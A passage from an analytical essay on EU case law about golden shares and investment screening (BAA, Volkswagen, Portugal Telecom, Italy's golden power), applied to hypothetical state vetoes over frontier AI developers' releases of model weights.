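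The European Court of Justice's press release *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003) divides the Spanish companies into two groups. Tabacalera sold tobacco and Argentaria was a commercial bank. Neither existed to provide a public service, so Spain had no acceptable reason to control them. It did have one for the oil, electricity and telecommunications companies, because a country needs their services in a crisis. But the government had nearly unlimited discretion over those companies too, and a Spanish court would have had no clear criteria for reviewing a refusal of approval. The system was due to expire after ten years, but that did not make it lawful.

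On the same day, the Court ruled against the British golden share in BAA, which owned seven international airports. The share followed the usual British pattern, and the company also needed a minister's consent to sell an airport. Britain argued that this was ordinary company law, because companies often issue classes of shares with different rights and investors who bought BAA shares knew what they were getting. It was so confident in this argument that it offered no public-interest justification.

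*Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003), the German text of the European Court of Justice's BAA judgment, rejects the argument that the state could avoid the treaty by writing its restrictions into BAA's articles of association. A 1986 act had required a minister to approve the articles, so the state had created the restrictions by using its public powers.

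The ruling leaves some room for a truly voluntary golden share. If a developer's founders and investors created a special share on their own initiative and gave it to a public body, the state could argue that it had used no public power. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had agreed to the share in order to get a permit, because granting permits is a public power.

The Commission first wrote to Britain about its golden share in BAA in February 1999. Britain changed nothing for some months after the judgment, and the Commission sent another formal notice in January 2004. *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal* reports that BAA's shareholders voted to cancel the share that July and the government redeemed it in October. The unlawful share lasted more than five years after the Commission's first letter. A frontier AI developer trains several generations of models in that time. The developer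 could seek faster relief in a national court, since the rules on capital apply directly, but it might not want a long fight with its own government.

Davies quotes the *Financial Times*, which summed up the lesson for governments as "Let go". He thought the Commission was unlikely to pursue golden shares in defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. The EU treaties give governments more freedom to protect essential security interests in the arms trade, which may be relevant to AI models built for armies, though not to a general chatbot.

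### The Netherlands and Volkswagen

The Dutch government kept special shares in the telecommunications company KPN and the postal company TPG when it privatized them. The companies needed its approval for decisions such as mergers, new share issues and changes to their articles of association. In September 2006 the Court held that these rights could deter investors even if the government never used them, because the state might have aims that conflicted with the companies' commercial interests.

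The Netherlands defended the TPG share as a way to guarantee a postal service for everyone. The Court accepted the aim, but found that the veto covered much more than the postal service and that the government didn't have to give reasons for using it. A golden share in Alphabet that covered all the group's decisions would also be too broad if its purpose were to stop dangerous AI models.

A 1960 German law gave public authorities extra influence over Volkswagen in three ways, although the company had no golden share in the narrow sense.

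- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned.
- Major decisions needed more than 80% of the votes instead of the usual 75%, so a holder of 20% could block them.
- The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they held any shares.

Lower Saxony owned about 20% of Volkswagen. The Volkswagen Law let it block major decisions with that stake, although ordinary German law required 25%, and limited shareholders' votes so that no other investor could outvote it. Germany argued that the law protected workers and small shareholders. In October 2007 the European Court of Justice rejected this defence because Germany hadn't explained why protecting either group required giving public authorities special powers.

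Germany then repealed the limit on votes and the right to appoint board members, but it kept the 80% rule. The Commission sued again and asked for a fine, but lost in October 2013 because the Court said its earlier judgment had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the limit on votes. Lower Saxony could therefore keep its power to block major decisions.

Later events suggest that a public owner is safer with a large stake and roughly matching votes than with a tiny stake and a powerful veto. Portugal had a tiny stake with a veto at Portugal Telecom, where it held 500 golden shares and the company had about a billion ordinary ones. In 2010 it used its golden shares to block the company's sale of its stake in the Brazilian mobile operator Vivo to Telefónica, although the other shareholders had approved the deal, as Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal*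 reports.

The Court ruled against Portugal within days. According to Courthouse News, the government had claimed it needed the shares to keep the network running during a war or terrorist attack, but failed to explain how the veto would help. Later that month Telefónica raised its offer from €7.15 billion to €7.5 billion and got the stake. The veto had delayed the sale by a few weeks and raised its price.

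### Two laws for AI developers

Together, these judgments form a four-part test. A special right must not discriminate against investors from other member states. It must serve a public interest that the Court recognizes, such as public security. It must be suitable, meaning it can help achieve its aim. And it must be proportionate, meaning it goes no further than necessary, follows criteria that companies know in advance, and lets them challenge a decision in court.

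Suppose a member state wants a say in every AI developer in the country. The first draft of its law requires each developer to give the state a share that lets a minister veto any major decision, including a model release, that is "contrary to the national interest".

The second draft covers only the release of weights. Developers must give 21 days' notice and supply their test results. The minister can object only if independent tests show the model could help someone make a biological weapon or disable hospitals or power grids. The minister must give written reasons, and a court can overturn the objection. The objection ends when testers confirm that the developer has fixed the problem.

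| Part of the test | Open-ended veto | Veto limited to defined dangers |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | Passes if it treats all EU investors alike | Passes on the same condition |
| Recognized public interest | Doubtful, because "national interest" could mean jobs or profits | Passes, as public security |
| Suitability | Hard to judge without a stated danger | Passes if a delay would really reduce the danger |
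| Proportionality | Fails, as in France and Spain | Probably passes, as in Belgium |

The Court would almost certainly find the open-ended veto unlawful. The limited one has a good chance of surviving, although opponents could challenge its suitability by arguing that holding back a domestic model protects nobody if a foreign developer has already published an equally dangerous one. The Court has also said in other cases that a government must pursue its aim consistently. A veto over one domestic developer but not its closest rival would be harder to defend than a veto over both, so in Europe a coverage gap can weaken the legal case as well as the policy.

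The model golden share sketched earlier for American developers would need changes to satisfy the Belgian judgment. Under that draft, a request to release weights is refused if the holder doesn't answer, whereas in Belgium the company could proceed unless the minister objected in time. A government could argue that the stricter rule is justified because nobody can recall published weights, and the Court does allow prior approval when a later check would not work. But a government that could block a release without ever answering would closely resemble those that lost before the Court.

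A veto over moving a developer's legal home abroad would conflict with Article 49. In a 2017 case about the Polish company Polbud, the Court held that a company may move its registered office to another member state even if it does no business there. A government could try to justify an exception for dangerous models, but it could not simply forbid developers to leave. If France passed a law covering every developer in the country, some might therefore move to Ireland.

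The EU's own AI Act may be the biggest obstacle. It already lets the Commission restrict or recall the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer could argue that this rules out a national veto, much as the Commission argued that the gas directive had dealt with Belgium's concern. That argument failed against Belgium because the directive's deadline had not yet passed, but the AI Act is already in force. The act doesn't apply to national security, so a government would have to show that its veto was a national security measure.

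A compelled stake would also face an obstacle in company law, because EU rules require the shareholders of a public limited company to approve any increase in its capital. In 1991 the Court applied these rules against Greece, which had ordered a struggling company to issue new shares without a shareholders' vote. In 2016 it accepted a similar order that Ireland had imposed on a failing bank during the financial crisis, but it stressed the threat to the financial system. A healthy listed developer is in a very different position. A European version of Sanders's levy would probably need a change in EU law, unless it applied only to private companies, which those rules don't cover.

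### From golden shares to golden powers

European governments now rely mainly on investment screening, the kind of review that Nippon Steel's offer for U.S. Steel had to pass. Italy lost several cases over its golden shares and replaced them in 2012 with "golden power", which lets the government intervene when a company with strategic assets changes hands, merges, or transfers those assets. In 2020 it extended the system to more industries, including AI and banking. A new AI developer can come under the law as soon as it has a strategic asset. But the government can use the power only when there is a transaction or a corporate decision about the assets, so it normally couldn't intervene when a developer released a new model to its customers.

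The system can also reach purely Italian deals. In November 2024 UniCredit offered about €10 billion for Banco BPM, another Milan bank. In April 2025 the government approved the takeover on condition that UniCredit give up most of its business in Russia within nine months, and that it maintain BPM's lending and the Italian investments of BPM's fund manager, Anima.

In July 2025 a court in Rome upheld the Russian condition on UniCredit's offer but struck down parts of the lending conditions. Two days later the Commission said that the conditions might breach Article 21 of the EU Merger Regulation. Under that article, the Commission alone judges the competition effects of very large mergers, and governments need a recognized interest, such as public security, to add conditions. UniCredit withdrew its offer later that month, blaming the uncertainty. In November the Commission opened a case against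 Italy over its use of golden power in banking.

Spain had provoked a similar dispute in 2006 by imposing conditions on a bid by the German energy company E.ON for Endesa. The European Commission declared those conditions incompatible with EU law in two decisions that year (European Commission, 2007), but E.ON still gave up its bid in 2007. In both cases the bidder withdrew while the government's conditions were still in place, whatever their legal merits. A developer trying to release a model before a rival would have even less time to wait for a ruling.

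Screening laws have to meet much the same standard as golden shares. In the Xella case of July 2023, the Court considered Hungary's decision to stop a Hungarian company from buying a local quarry. The buyer belonged to a group with German and Luxembourg companies and an ultimate parent in Bermuda. Hungary said it was protecting supplies of gravel, sand and clay for construction. The Court held that the risk to those supplies was not a threat to society serious enough to justify restricting freedom of establishment, and noted that the quarry supplied only about 0.5 per cent of the country's output.

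A state could make a much better security case for a frontier AI developer than for a gravel pit. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revised screening regulation that requires every member state to review foreign investments in the most sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI. It also covers purchases by foreign-controlled EU companies, which the earlier regulation mostly left out. Governments get 18 months to apply it after it enters into force.

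In 2026, a member state can screen buyers of its AI developers much more easily than it can veto what the developers do, although the Court's test still applies to both.

The United Kingdom has not had to follow these rules since the end of 2020, when its transition out of the EU ended. It can write golden shares as broadly as its own law permits, and it obtained its golden share in Royal Mail without having to satisfy the European Court of Justice. Its screening law also requires buyers to seek approval before acquiring more than 25% of certain AI companies. Parliament could now give ministers an open-ended veto over every AI developer in the country without breaching Article 63.
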